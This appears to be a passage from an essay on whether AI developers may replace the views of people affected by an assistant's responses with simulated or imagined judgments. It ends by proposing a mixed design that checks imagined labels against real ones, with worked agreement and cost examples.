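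In another of Alcoff's examples, President George H. W. Bush declared in 1989 that the Panamanian people wanted their ruler, Manuel Noriega, out of power, and then planned an invasion. Bush could have been right about what Panamanians wanted without having their permission to invade. A developer would make a similar mistake if it correctly predicted that flatmates dislike short notice and then treated that prediction as their consent to whatever rule it wrote about notice.

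Agnew and colleagues apply this concern to language models. They reviewed 16 papers and products that simulate human participants. Fourteen gave speed or scale as a reason, and eight mentioned lower costs. Some of the problems they found are technical, and better models may solve them. For example, a model's training may end before a scandal changes public opinion, so the model keeps predicting the old views.

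Better simulation would still leave the affected people without power over the study. Real participants can refuse to answer, withdraw their data, say that the question is wrong or report an unethical study to a regulator. When a model takes their place, either the developer holds these powers or nobody does. A flatmate asked to choose between leaving by Sunday and leaving in a month might answer that the user should move instead. The rating form has no place for that answer, so even a perfect prediction of the flatmate's choice would miss it.

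One could object that the flatmate has no right to approve the message. People write to their flatmates without consulting them about the wording, and friends help with such messages without consulting them either. This is a good objection for a single message, but it is weaker for a rule that shapes millions of messages, because the people who receive them have no other way to influence how the assistant treats them.

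Asking people doesn't automatically give them authority. OpenAI's real contractors did not decide how the company would use their ratings. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that their own process was not fully participatory. After a further review, they also suggested that experts might sometimes need to overrule a community, for instance when its rules conflict with human rights.

A few recruited people can't speak for everyone in their position either. In *Speaking for Others*, Salkin describes "informal political representatives", who speak for a group that neither elected nor selected them. Someone can become one just because an audience treats them as one. Townsend and Lupin discuss people whom others keep treating as spokespersons even though neither they nor their group accept the role. A developer does something similar if it records one wheelchair user's preference as the view of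 disabled people.

According to Stanford University's account of Salkin's work, such expectations can also leave members of marginalised groups with all the work of explaining. A rater who answers only for themselves has an easier task. If a developer wants someone to represent tenants, it could ask a tenants' association to choose that person, and it could let them block a rule.

### People a developer can't ask

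Some affected people have no opinion to report. An infant is affected by whether its parents follow an assistant's advice about sleep but has no opinion of the advice, so raters have no first-person label to predict. They have to judge the infant's welfare instead, and a paediatrician's knowledge is more useful for this than trying to imagine being the infant.

Asking the people affected by a response for their opinions can do harm. Suppose a user wants advice on talking to a sister who drinks too much. If the developer contacts the sister, she learns that the user has discussed her drinking with a chatbot. If the user is planning to leave a violent partner, contacting the partner could put the user in danger. Even when asking is harmless, the user would have to wait for the reply, and the other person might not want to hear from an AI company.

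The developer could remove the identifying details and show the request to people whose relatives have confronted them about drinking. These people can describe what it is like to be confronted, though not what this particular sister would say. If the developer trained the assistant on their answers, it also wouldn't need to contact the sister of each later user.

Agnew and colleagues take the argument from harm seriously. Six of the proposals they reviewed were meant to protect participants, and one gave the example of experiments on what to say to someone who is suicidal. They accept that the technical faults of simulations don't undermine this reason for using them, but they think developers should ask communities whether they want to give up their role. People who have recovered from a suicidal crisis may prefer to leave such ratings to clinicians, or they may think their own experience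 is essential to the ratings.

### Checking imagined judgments against real ones

Developers can both imagine people's views and ask for them. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues that models can complement human participants but can't replace them. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes a test for health chatbots that uses both data from community members and experts' views to decide what to evaluate and how to judge it. The DeepMind discussions also used a mixture, with experts and a model producing the samples and real people then judging them.

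For the flatmate's request and others like it, a mixed design could work as follows:

1. Raters or a model label every request from each party's viewpoint.
2. The developer shows a random sample to people who have been in those positions, with two people per position judging each request.
3. It compares the imagined labels with the real ones, separately for each viewpoint and topic.
4. It corrects viewpoints that are wrong in a consistent direction and drops those that do no better than the raters' own views.

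Asking two people in each position provides a standard for the imagined labels, because it shows how often people in the same position agree. Suppose two former flatmates agree with each other on 80% of 200 sampled requests, and the imagined labels match a former flatmate's on 78%. The imagined labels are then about as good as another flatmate's. If the imagined landlord matches real landlords on 62% of requests and the raters' own views match them on 65%, the landlord viewpoint should be dropped, because there is no evidence that it adds anything. The imagined landlord may not be worse than the raters' own views, since each of these figures has a margin of error of about six or seven points with 200 requests.

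Correcting a viewpoint's individual labels is harder than correcting its overall acceptance rate. Suppose the imagined flatmate accepts 60% of messages and vetoes 40%. The sample shows that real flatmates accept only 70% of the messages in the first group and 10% of those in the second. The developer can estimate that real flatmates would accept 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46% of all messages, but this doesn't identify which of the accepted messages real flatmates would veto. To find those, the developer needs more labels from real flatmates, starting with messages that could leave someone homeless.

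At the earlier prices, asking two people in each of three positions about a sample of 200 requests would cost $1,860. Imagined labels on all 1,000 requests would add $1,350, for a total of $3,210, compared with $4,650 for asking one person in each position about every request. For 10,000 similar requests, the mixed design would cost $15,360 and the full one $46,500, because the sample doesn't have to grow with the number of requests. The sample does have to change when the developer adds new topics or replaces the model that produces the imagined labels.

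Dropping a viewpoint that fails the check leaves the party it represented unprotected. If the labels from the imagined flatmate's position are unreliable, the developer should replace them with labels from real flatmates, or at least avoid training on requests where the flatmate has a lot to lose.

Comparing labels also can't reveal a party nobody thought to include. In the first discussion with each group, DeepMind asked participants what was missing from the samples, and used their answers to choose samples for the second discussion. A developer could ask its former flatmates the same question. One of them might point out that neither message mentions the deposit, or that a third tenant will have to cover the rent.
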